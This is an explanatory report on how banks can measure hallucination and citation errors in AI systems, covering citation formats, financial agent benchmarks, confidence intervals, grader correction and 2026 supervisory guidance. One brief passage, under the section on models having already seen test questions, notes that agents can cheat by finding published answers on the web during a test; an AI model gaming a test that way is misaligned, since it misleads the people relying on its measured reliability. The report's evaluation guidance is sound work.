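2. The system searches 718 articles from 12 documents and adds any article that is one reference away from the best results.
3. A ranking model compares the candidates with three versions of the question, from the original wording to a general description, and each article keeps its best rank.
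4. The answering model writes each claim under the rule it comes from, and then writes the final answer.

An ordinary RAG system instead writes the answer first and lists its sources at the end. The table compares the two approaches using the same answering model, Qwen3.6-35B. The F1 scores are lower than the other two columns imply, probably because the researchers averaged each measure over the questions.

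| System | Citation precision | Citation recall | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 52.3% | 50.6% | 46.7% |
| RefWalk, with sources listed at the end | 57.0% | 56.3% | 51.8% |
| RefWalk, with each claim under its rule | 68.0% | 53.6% | 54.9% |

Writing each claim under its rule raised precision by 11 percentage points and lowered recall by about three. Ju and Lee consider this a good tradeoff because they regard a false citation as much more dangerous than a missing one. A bank might disagree, because a compliance officer can discover a false citation by looking it up, but nothing in the answer would show that a reporting duty is missing. The format also doesn't guarantee that a rule supports the claims listed under it, so someone still has to check.

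The main difficulty was finding all the provisions. RefWalk's top ten search results contained the full set for 90% of the simplest questions, which need 1.3 provisions on average, but for 11% of the hardest, which need about six. An answer gets credit for citing the right article even if it cites the wrong paragraph. When the paragraph had to match as well, RefWalk's citation F1 fell from 54.9% to 38.1%.

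Some of the missing citations may not have been necessary. Four people who administer research funding reviewed 60 of the questions. For 20% of these, at least two reviewers agreed that the reference list contained an unnecessary provision, while no two agreed that any list lacked a needed provision. A system that leaves out the unnecessary provision loses recall. The lists in *FinRegQA-EU* can instead lower a good answer's precision, because a regulator's reply may omit relevant provisions.

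A bank can reduce both problems by having its experts mark each provision as required or acceptable. Only the required ones count towards recall, and citing an acceptable one doesn't lower precision. In the Norhaven example, Articles 13 and 54 would be required and Article 14 acceptable. Precision would rise from 0.20 to 0.40, while recall would stay at 0.50 because the answer leaves out the quarterly report.

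## Trials of complete systems

In many of the tests so far, the model received its documents or searched a fixed collection. A working system may also search the web and a regulator's database, open filings, run calculations and write up the result, choosing each step itself. Developers call such a system an agent.

An agent can introduce a wrong figure at any step. It may open last year's filing, rely on an outdated web page, send a faulty query to a database, or copy a correct result wrongly into its answer. The reader sees only the wrong figure in each case, so a test suite for agents has to keep a step record of every query, the documents it returned and their dates, the figures the agent took from them, each calculation and the final text. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) argue in *BIGFINANCEBENCH* that financial research is useful for a decision only if another analyst can audit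 its sources, periods, accounting definitions, assumptions and calculations.

### Tracing one wrong answer

One task in *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a test of financial search agents, is to calculate Meta's 2025 advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all American social media advertising revenue. The agent must add four quarterly figures from Meta's disclosures to get $85.278 billion, then divide that by the $117.70 billion given in an industry report. The correct answer is 72.45%.

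Suppose an agent answers 70.94%, and the tester opens this invented step record.

| Step | What the agent did | What the tester finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for Meta's quarterly results and opened Meta's own releases | Right kind of source |
| 2 | Took $18.259, $18.259, $21.331 and $25.643 billion | The second figure should be $20.045 billion |
| 3 | Opened the industry report and took $117.70 billion | Right source and figure |
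| 4 | Added the quarters to get $83.492 billion | Correct sum of wrong inputs |
| 5 | Divided by $117.70 billion to get 70.94% | Correct division |
| 6 | Wrote "70.94%" | Matches step 5 |

The record showed that the agent had opened the first-quarter release twice. The tester couldn't have known this from the answer of 70.94% alone, because dividing the correct revenue by a wrong market total of $120.21 billion gives the same figure. A better calculator would not have prevented the error.

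This pattern is common in longer work. *DeepFinance* (Hahn et al., 2026) tested agents on 21 private equity and investment banking tasks that take a professional 27 hours on average. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra with maximum reasoning, met 57.6% of the experts' criteria. The leading models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, and also found evidence that mattered to the decision but didn't act on it.

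FinFIRST awards points for each stage of a task. In the Meta task, it gives 20 points for finding the two sources, 50 for extracting the right figures and 30 for the calculation and final answer. The agent in the example would get 40 points. It would lose 30 for using the wrong quarter and all 30 for the calculation, because the calculation criteria require the exact total and percentage. An agent that gathered all the right figures but declined to calculate would get 70.

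Across 123 tasks, the 15 model configurations did worse on calculation and answers than on finding information. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, since one wrong input can make a model fail every later criterion. Claude Opus 5 earned the highest share of points (87.59%), but GPT-5.6 Sol fully completed the highest share of tasks (71.54%).

Systems with similar totals can also differ on the separate scores. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both earned about 81% of the points, but GLM-5.3 scored 78.56% for its sources and Kimi K3 only 70.70%. A bank that has to defend its figures to an auditor might therefore prefer GLM-5.3.

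### The Finance Agent benchmark

The testing company Vals AI runs the best-known public test of financial agents. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. Experts from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms wrote 537 questions about American listed companies, and a second expert reviewed each one. The questions range from finding a quarter's revenue to estimating how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions.

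Each model had separate tools to search the web, search the American regulator's filing database, save the text of a web page, and retrieve passages from the saved text. The prompt included the current date because models otherwise tended to guess it, sometimes wrongly.

The scoring breaks the expert's answer into separate checks. One question is how gross profit per car at the dealer Carvana changed between 2019 and 2024. A model has to give both amounts ($2,852 and $7,196), the annual growth rate of 20.3%, and two reasons for the increase. A judge looks for each point and then checks whether anything in the answer contradicts the expert's. This contradiction check catches some hallucinations, but it can't catch an invented statement on a subject the expert didn't mention.

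OpenAI's o3 scored highest in 2025, with an average of 46.8% across nine equally weighted types of question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning answered slightly more questions correctly overall, 52.0% to o3's 51.4%. On average, o3 took about three minutes and cost $3.79 per question, compared with 17 minutes and $25.66 for a human expert.

The step records show that models failed in different ways. Bigeard and colleagues compared four models on a question about the defence company RTX's future contractual obligations. OpenAI's o1 used the right tools in the right order but got the answer wrong. Llama 4 Maverick searched for documents and then answered without properly reading them. Across the whole test, Llama also tried to extract information from documents that did not exist. A bank could catch this last fault by having the system reject any request for a document it hasn't saved, but that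 check would not catch o1's error.

Vals AI has revised the test three times since then.

| Version | Results from | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2025 | o3 | 46.8% |
| 1.1 | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.37% |
| 2 | October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 65.40% |
| 2.1 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% |

Finance Agent scores depend on the benchmark version as well as the model, so a higher score does not always mean progress. Anyone who quotes a score should name the version. According to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1*, version 1.1 kept the size and categories of the original set but replaced many relative dates, such as "last three quarters", with exact ones. Version 2 has 927 harder questions and stricter limits on rounding. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.37% on version 1.1 and 51.51% on version 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.59% on version 2 and 67.85% on version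 2.1.

Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* ranks Gemini 4 Neon second, with 68.56%, and Claude Opus 5.5 third in its latest results. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models on general tests, ranks 27th with 60.75%.

### Why 69% accuracy does not mean 31% hallucination

In Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, each question has weighted checks, some of which are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers that a satisfactory answer must contain. A task scores zero if the answer fails a dealbreaker or the agent doesn't finish within two hours. An abstention would normally score zero too, because it lacks the required facts. The published results don't list abstentions separately.

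Systems can therefore lose marks for abstaining or timing out as well as for false answers, so, as in the tests without documents, accuracy alone doesn't give a hallucination rate. With partial credit, an answer can also lose marks for leaving out a minor point even if everything in it is true. In version 2, Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.40% with partial credit but passed every check on only 55.79% of questions.

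A bank can obtain the missing count of false answers by running the test itself. Vals AI has released 27 of the version 2 questions and the code that gives models their tools. The bank would need to sort every zero score into false answers, abstentions and time-outs, and look for false statements in the answers that scored well. The resulting rate would be very rough with so few questions, but the bank could use the same method on its own questions.

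High-scoring answers need checking because the scoring covers only the points on the list, as with the regenold checklists. One of Vals AI's sample questions asks whether the health insurer Centene had to pay policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. American insurers owe rebates if they spend too small a share of premiums on medical care. The sample answer, which passed every check, calculates that Centene spent 86.2% in 2020 and 91.9% in 2025, above the 85% minimum, and concludes that the company owed nothing on a company-wide basis.

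According to the same answer, the law applies the minimum to individual plans, not to the company as a whole, and Centene had recorded rebate liabilities of $238 million at the end of 2020 and $294 million at the end of 2025. If so, some plans did owe rebates, and a plain "no" would be misleading. Including this detail improved the answer, but a shorter answer without it might have passed the same checks. The long answer also contains dozens of other figures, and a perfect score doesn't show that anyone verified them all.

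### Answers that change from day to day

The Finance Agent questions have fixed answers, but bank staff also ask questions whose correct answers can change from one day to the next, such as the latest share price, interest rate or reported profit.

FinSearchComp, a 2025 test of search agents, has 635 questions written by experts. Some require current data, while others require past figures or longer investigations. After the market closes, a program updates the reference answers to the current-data questions. The scoring marks only the final answer as right or wrong. FinFIRST points out that this scoring can't show which step failed or whether a correct answer had proper evidence behind it.

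*LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends daily updating to every question. Each question is stored with a short program that requests a value from a professional financial data service. A typical question asks for a company's latest disclosed return on equity. The wording never changes, but the program runs every day and saves a dated reference answer. The test excludes questions that contain a calendar date, so a model has to work out which day or reporting period is the latest.

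Over three consecutive days, 70% of the reference answers changed. Most of one day's answers were wrong a day later, even allowing for small differences. An agent that relies on memory or an old web page will therefore fail most of the test. Six models with ordinary web search scored between 70.9% and 76.7%.

LiveSearch doesn't separate errors from abstentions either, because it scores each answer only on whether it matches the day's value. An agent that reports that it can't find today's rate gets the same score as one that presents last week's rate as current. Up to 29.1% of the weakest model's answers could therefore be hallucinations.

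Some failures may also reflect a difference between sources. The agents search the public web, while the reference answers come from a professional service that may define a measure differently. A step record that stored the agent's source, the date on the page and the time the agent opened it would help the tester tell an outdated figure from a current one that uses a different definition.

Gulati, Singhania and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Intelligence in Large Language Models*, check every verifiable figure in an answer against company filings and other official documents. They define the hallucination rate as the share of these figures that fail the check, so abstentions, which contain no figures, don't affect it. A system could lower its rate by stating very few figures, so a bank should read the rate alongside the paper's separate completeness score.

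The paper's definition is more useful than its ranking. SuperInvesting, the product named in the paper's full title, ranked first. The paper gives the number of questions as "95+" in one place and 71 in another.

### Evidence from systems in use

Trials in real use can reveal errors that a benchmark misses, because staff and customers ask questions that no test designer thought of. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms assess their systems with help from the regulator and a technical partner. The FCA lists NatWest, Monzo, Santander and Scottish Widows among the first participants. According to QA Financial's *Barclays, UBS and Lloyds join FCA's live AI testing push in UK*, a second group began testing in April 2026 and will continue until the end of the year.

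The scheme covers the whole AI system, which the FCA defines as the people, processes and technology that together produce a result, including the data pipeline and human oversight. By that definition, a trial of the Norhaven system would also have to measure how often the analyst catches the wrong margin before it reaches a client. The FCA does not approve or certify the systems it helps to test, so a bank can't present its participation as proof of accuracy.

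The FCA's *AI in financial services*, published in October 2026, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. They draw on AI Live Testing, supervisory work and other contacts with firms. These examples can help a bank design a trial, but estimating an error rate requires counting the answers checked and how many of them were false. The evaluation report on AI Live Testing is not due until the first quarter of 2027, according to the FCA's *FS25/5*.

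A case from Australia shows that false citations can get past a firm's own checks. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte gave the country's employment department a report on the computer system that enforces welfare rules. The report cited academic works that don't exist and attributed an invented quotation to a court judgment. A university researcher noticed the faulty references after the department published the report. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to repay part of its fee. The report wasn't about finance, but a bank runs the same risk if it sends a regulator a report with unchecked references.

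Cases like this don't show how often such errors happen, because they become public only when someone notices them. Collections of complaints have the same limitation. Gulati and colleagues gathered 432 negatively rated answers from a working financial assistant. These can show what kinds of mistakes users object to, but calculating an error rate would also require the total number of answers. Users may also have disliked some correct answers and accepted some false ones.

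The hallucination rate based on user reports can be much lower than the true rate. For example, if 300 of a system's 10,000 answers contain a hallucination and users report 40 of them, the reported rate is 0.4% but the true rate is 3%. Cho and colleagues estimated a rate of about 22% for a Korean financial chatbot. Their estimate is more informative than a count of complaints because assessors read the chatbot's answers and looked for errors.

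Firms also decide which results to publish. AI Live Testing is voluntary, and a bank with a well-controlled system is probably more willing to join than one with a troubled system. A firm that abandons a pilot because of its error rate has little reason to announce it. Published trials therefore probably overstate how reliable systems are across the industry. A bank can avoid this bias for its own system by keeping the step record of every answer and having experts check a random sample of all answers.

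## What a measured error rate can and cannot show

Suppose a bank's experts check a random sample of 300 answers from the bank's system and find hallucinations in 15. The measured rate is 5%, but another 300 answers would probably give a slightly different figure. The 95% confidence interval, which expresses this uncertainty, runs from 3.1% to 8.1%. If the bank drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

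This calculation treats the 300 answers as a sample from a larger set. *New Report*, from the American standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a test from its accuracy on all similar questions (summarising Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*). Two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions but not on the larger set. A bank nearly always needs the figure for the larger set, and that figure has a wider interval.

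### Small groups of questions

FAITH's hardest level has only ten items in the main set. According to Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 9 of them right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 8 and GPT-4.1 got 3. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the share of right answers, *n* is the number of questions and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It gives about 60% to 98% for Gemini and 49% to 94% for Claude. These ten items therefore can't show which of the two is better, even setting aside the doubts about Claude's published results by level. GPT-4.1's interval is 11% to 60%, so even a gap of six right answers out of ten is only just large enough to suggest a real difference.

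Language model researchers often use a simpler formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the standard error as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), then adds 1.96 standard errors to *p* and subtracts the same amount to get the interval. For 9 right answers out of 10, the interval is 71% to 109%, although no model can get more than 100% right. For 10 out of 10, the interval has zero width, as if the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such intervals are usually much too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Many financial tests are that small once the tester splits the results by kind of error.

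### Tests without errors

A test in which the system makes no errors doesn't show that its error rate is zero. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of *n* right answers in a row is (1 − *r*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives the upper 95% bound:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The JurisTech test had 45 questions. If a system makes no errors on that many questions, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 6.4%. A system that gives a false answer to one question in 16 could still pass such a test by luck. A tester can estimate this bound by dividing 3 by the number of questions.

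To support a claim that the error rate is below 1%, a bank needs about 299 questions without an error. If it allows one error, it needs 473. The bank has to fix the number of questions and permitted errors before it starts. If it restarts after each error until it gets 299 correct answers in a row, even a poor system will eventually pass.

The same bound applies to detectors. Panda (2026), in *FinVerBench*, asked models whether sets of company accounts were consistent, and one model raised no false alarms on 43 sound sets. Its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6.7%.

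### Questions from the same filing

The intervals so far assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same filing usually aren't. If the system overlooks the words "in millions" in Norhaven's annual report, it may get most of the questions about that report wrong. The bank therefore learns less from ten questions about one filing than from one question about each of ten filings.

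The design effect measures how much information the bank loses:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

*m* is the number of questions per filing. The correlation ρ is 0 if errors are no more alike within a filing than between filings, and 1 if, for each filing, the system gets every question right or every question wrong. With 10 questions per filing and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. If the 300 answers in the opening example came from 30 filings, they would provide only as much information as about 107 independent answers. The interval around the 5% error rate would widen to between 2.2% and 10.9%, and the bank would need about 840 correct answers with no errors, instead of 299, to support a rate below 1%.

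The 0.2 is only an assumption. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured ρ for two other kinds of test and found about 0.74 for school mathematics problems made from the same template and about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project.

| ρ | Design effect, 10 questions per source | What 300 questions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.4 | 221 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 107 |
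| 0.74 | 7.7 | 39 |

Qiu also measured how much scores vary from one set of questions to another. With 100 mathematics problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points. With 100 problems from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Builders of financial tests often use templates too. A program wrote most of the FinanceBench questions from templates, so the questions may be related by template as well as by company.

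A bank can estimate ρ from an earlier test of its own. Qiu found that such estimates predicted the extra variation well for simple accuracy. The new test can't supply a reliable estimate if it covers only a few sources. In the programming tasks, intervals based on the test's own data contained the true score only 53% of the time with two projects, and never with one. If experts have time to write 100 more questions, writing them about new filings is usually better.

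### Repeated runs

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. Miller divides the variance of a test score into two parts:

variance = (*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

*V* is how much questions differ in difficulty, *W* is how much the answers to one question vary between runs, and *K* is the number of runs per question. More runs shrink only the part of the variance that comes from *W*. In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs cut the variance by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

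A tester should average the runs for each question and treat that average as one result. If five runs of the same 300 questions are counted as 1,500 independent answers, the confidence interval will be too narrow.

The measured error rate also depends on how the tester combines the runs. Suppose the system invents the monthly audit in one run out of five. Averaging the runs gives a 20% error rate on that question, which is the risk for an employee who asks once. If the tester instead gives full credit whenever any run is right, the question is scored as correct, even though there is a 67% chance that at least one of five employees asking it separately would get the invented rule.

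Testers sometimes lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words, to get steadier results. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Answers also still vary at a temperature of zero, partly because of how providers process requests in batches, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. A bank should test at the temperature its staff will use.

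### Comparing two models on the same questions

A bank choosing between two models should give both the same questions and compare the answers one by one. In an invented example, model A gets 30 of 300 questions wrong (10%) and model B gets 18 wrong (6%).

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 267 | 3 |
| A wrong | 15 | 15 |

If the bank treats the two scores as separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 8.3 points, so the models might be equally good. That calculation ignores the fact that both models got the same 15 questions wrong, probably because those questions were hard. The paired calculation uses only the 18 questions on which the models differed, 15 in B's favour and 3 in A's. It gives an interval of 1.3 to 6.7 points, which is good evidence that B makes fewer errors. The bank gets this extra precision without writing more questions or grading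 more answers, but it has to keep the result for every question as well as the totals.

Even paired tests need many questions to detect small differences. Miller gives a formula for the number needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a given gap. If two models disagree on 6% of questions, as here, detecting a four-point gap takes about 290 questions, and detecting a one-point gap takes about 4,700. Published rankings often depend on far fewer questions. Mint-Ag's lead on FinanceBench, for example, was apparently two answers out of 150. If two equally good models differed on only two questions, one or the other would win both half the time.

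### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

All these calculations assume that the grader labels every answer correctly. When a detector or judge does the grading, the share of answers it flags can be far from the true hallucination rate. A bank can correct the figure if it knows the grader's sensitivity (1 minus the miss rate) and its specificity (1 minus the false-alarm rate):

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

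Suppose the grader flags 5% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The estimated hallucination rate is then (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77, or 2.6%. It is lower than 5% because more than half of the flags are false alarms. At that rate, 260 of 10,000 answers would be hallucinated, and the grader would flag 208 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 292 of the 9,740 sound answers, for a total of 500 flags.

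The bank has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from answers that experts have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include it. They measure the share of correct answers, so anyone who uses their formulas for hallucinations has to swap sensitivity and specificity. After the swap, the variance of the corrected rate *r* is

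[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *r*²*S*(1 − *S*)/*a* + (1 − *r*)²*C*(1 − *C*)/*b*] / (*S* + *C* − 1)²

where *f* is the flagged rate among *n* answers, *S* is the sensitivity measured on *a* hallucinated answers, and *C* is the specificity measured on *b* sound ones.

If the grader checks 2,000 answers and the experts have labelled 100 hallucinated and 200 sound ones, the interval around the 2.6%, with Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, runs from 0 to 5.5%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which is estimated from only six false alarms. With 1,000 labelled sound answers, the interval narrows to between 0.7% and 4.5%. Labelled sound answers matter most because nearly all the system's answers are sound, so a small change in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. If that rate were 4% instead of 3%, the estimate would fall from 2.6% to 1.3%.

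The bank may do better to estimate the rate without the grader. If the experts label 300 randomly chosen answers and find eight hallucinations, the estimated rate is 2.7%, with an interval of 1.4% to 5.2%. This is narrower than the interval the bank gets by using 300 labels to check the grader. Lee and colleagues show that the correction helps most when about half the answers are wrong, which shouldn't be true of a system that a bank is considering. A grader is still useful for finding individual errors, and a very accurate one can make the estimate more precise.

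### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If this number is close to zero, the grader flags sound and hallucinated answers at almost the same rate, and the correction magnifies small errors. Llama 3.1 8B missed 4% of the hallucinations in K-FinHallu but flagged 88% of the sound answers, which gives a value of 0.08. Dividing by 0.08 turns an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate into an error of 12.5 points in the corrected rate.

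The formula can also give a negative error rate, which is impossible. If the grader flags 2% of answers but its measured false-alarm rate is 3%, the estimate is −1.3%. This may be chance, or the grader may perform differently on the bank's answers than on the ones the experts labelled. The second explanation is more likely if the labelled hallucinations are planted errors rather than natural ones.

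Comparisons between models are even riskier, because a grader may judge one model's answers more accurately than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from general biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's uncorrected verdicts made it appear 12.7 points worse. Correcting both scores with the same sensitivity and specificity made Gemma appear 33 points worse, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but it did better with Qwen's.

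Measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each model removed the confident wrong result, but left an interval too wide to be useful. Another method, which relies more on the experts' labels when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and making a weaker claim when they are low or differ clearly between models.

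### Test questions that models have already seen

Even an accurate error rate with a narrow confidence interval is misleading if the test doesn't represent the bank's work. For example, the test questions may have been in the model's training data. The model may then reproduce the reference answer from memory and do worse on a new question of the same kind.

There is good evidence that models memorise financial data. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o recalled closing values of the S&P 500 share index with an error of less than 1% for dates covered by its training data. The errors were much larger for later dates. This doesn't prove that the questions from FinanceBench or any other financial test have leaked. Artificial Analysis found almost no difference between models' scores on its public and private questions, so publication doesn't always distort the results.

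New questions don't fully solve the problem, because a model may also remember the filing itself. A bank can reduce this risk by using filings published after the model's training data ends. The bank can also change a figure in its copy of a filing and every total that depends on that figure. If the model answers with the original figure, it is relying on memory.

Agents can also cheat by finding the published answers on the web during the test. Someone reading the step record would see this.

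### Test questions unlike staff questions

The mix of questions can change the error rate as much as the choice of model. Suppose a system gets 2% of simple lookups and 15% of calculations wrong. On a test with 80% lookups and 20% calculations, its error rate is 4.6%. If staff ask 40% lookups and 60% calculations, it will get 9.8% of their questions wrong. As with kinds of planted error, a bank can adjust for the mix if the test reports a separate error rate for each kind of question, but it can't adjust for kinds that the test leaves out.

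Small differences in the documents can also change the measured error rate. Panda planted errors in accounts taken from 10-K data and gave models one version with exact figures and another with the rounded figures that companies normally publish. The best-calibrated model found all the errors in the exact version but only 79% in the rounded one. A test with only exact figures would have overstated how well the model does with ordinary accounts.

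The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends matching a test's wording, style of interaction and difficulty to real use as far as practical. A bank can do this most easily by taking questions from its own logs, including the vague and misspelled ones. If the system isn't in use yet, the bank could collect the questions staff now put to colleagues. One weakness of logs is that staff may avoid questions they expect the system to get wrong, then start asking them once it improves.

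### Averages that hide rare, severe errors

An error rate usually gives every error the same weight. Suppose system A makes 400 errors in 10,000 answers, and four of them are serious enough to harm a client or break a rule. System B makes 200 errors in 10,000 answers, but 50 are that serious. B is much more dangerous even though its error rate is half of A's.

Random testing is a poor way to find rare, severe errors. If one answer in 1,000 contains such an error, a test of 300 questions has only a 26% chance of including any. A bank would need to test about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At the same rate, a system that answers 100,000 questions a year would produce about 100 answers with severe errors.

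The bank therefore needs a second set of questions aimed at the worst errors it can foresee, such as a wrong payment to a client, a missed reporting deadline or an invented exemption from a capital rule. It should keep the results separate from those of the random sample. The targeted questions can show that a severe error is possible and how easily it occurs, but they can't show how often it will occur in daily use, because the bank chose these questions for their difficulty.

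### Public and private tests

The main advantage of a public test is that outsiders can check it. Tesseract Academy found the conflicting reference answers in FinanceBench only because the files were public. Public tests also help a bank compare many models before it pays for a trial, and check its own setup. If a model scores much lower at the bank than in published results, the cause may be a faulty prompt or a provider that runs a weaker version of the model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement of draft guidance, says that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money.

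A private test can use the bank's own documents and its staff's real questions, and models are much less likely to have seen it. But it is usually smaller, nobody outside the bank can find its faulty reference answers, and its score can't be compared with anyone else's. It also becomes less informative if developers keep changing the prompt until the score improves, because they fit the system to those particular questions. The International Network recommends tuning on one set of questions and reporting results from another, with 20% to 30% of the questions held back as a starting point. For a bank with 300 questions, that leaves at most 90, and even a perfect score on those is compatible with an error rate of 3.3%.

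NIST (2026) has started a programme in which organisations submit private data and NIST tests models on it without releasing the data, so the results are comparable and the questions stay secret. It began in July with three tests and results from a single model, so it can't yet help a bank choose a system. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method that NIST has drafted for organisations that want to build their own tests.

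For now, a bank probably needs both public and private tests. It can use public tests to narrow the choice of models and check its setup, but it should base its decision on the error rate from private questions that resemble its staff's work.

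## Reporting results to risk teams

A risk team reads a test report to decide whether to approve a particular use of a system, restrict it, allow it under closer monitoring or reject it. The tester should therefore report results separately for each use. A risk team might let staff use the system in the Norhaven example to look up operating margins but not to explain capital rules.

### What supervisors expect as of December 2026

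Most of what supervisors have published about generative AI is guidance, which leaves firms to choose an acceptable error rate. On April 17, 2026, three US federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the new text as Bulletin 2026-13, and the Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2. The new guidance excludes generative AI, including large language models, because the technology is new and changing quickly. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it.

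A bank's general risk management still has to cover generative systems such as language models, and supervisors can still act against unsafe or unsound practices, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank monitors, tests and challenges these systems.

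On November 4, 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54, announced a framework for its examiners that covers generative systems and agents. "Super intelligence" is a recent executive order's term for the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, so the framework applies to ordinary chatbots as well as more advanced systems. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises several parts that matter for a test report.

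| Topic | What examiners may consider |
|---|---|
| Documentation | What the system is and isn't designed to do, who may use it, which data it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it |
| Testing | Whether the range, rigour, frequency and independence of the tests suit the importance of the use |
| Monitoring | Average performance, and rare events that could cause material harm |
| Internal reporting | Important uses and their accountable owners, significant changes, incidents, compensation for customers, and the results of checks on controls |

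The OCC's framework for bank examiners is not binding. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that banks don't have to assess themselves against it. They can use it to anticipate an examiner's questions.

State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. It covers generative AI (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). By November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and setting expectations for how banks document its use (PYMNTS, *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process*, 2026).

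Insurers face similar questions from American state regulators. The regulators' association, the NAIC, has been piloting an AI questionnaire in 12 states since March 2026. Some states have used it in examinations they had already planned, and others have sent it out separately. Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI systems evaluation tool* lists the questionnaire's four parts, which cover how much AI an insurer uses, how the insurer governs it, the details of high-risk systems, and the data behind the models.

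Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions in November 2025. Under the draft, which covers generative AI and agents, firms should keep an inventory of their AI uses, rate how much each one matters, and test and monitor it accordingly. The draft gave firms 12 months to adapt after final publication. The central bank's guidelines aren't law, but a firm that ignores them can get a worse risk assessment. In Britain, the FCA last updated its examples of good practice on December 1, 2026.

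The EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and their instructions to state how accurate they are, but it doesn't set a percentage. In finance, the high-risk uses are judging people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. They don't apply to a system that only answers analysts' questions about company accounts, but they would if a loan officer used the same system to judge whether a customer could repay.

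Older laws also apply to a firm whether a person or a model makes the mistake. For example, a bank is still responsible if a model's false answer causes it to miss a reporting deadline.

### What to put in the report

The report should begin with the exact model version, the effort setting, the prompt, the search tool, the date of the document store and any detector that screens the answers. The model's name is not enough, since the prompt's layout alone can change the score a great deal, as it did on FinanceBench.

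The report should then state the permitted use in a sentence or two, naming the users, the kinds of question they may ask and what they may do with the answers. For example, "Analysts may look up figures in annual reports for internal notes" is specific enough for an auditor to check whether staff have stayed within the limits, while "research support" is too vague. The report should also list the uses that the test did not cover.

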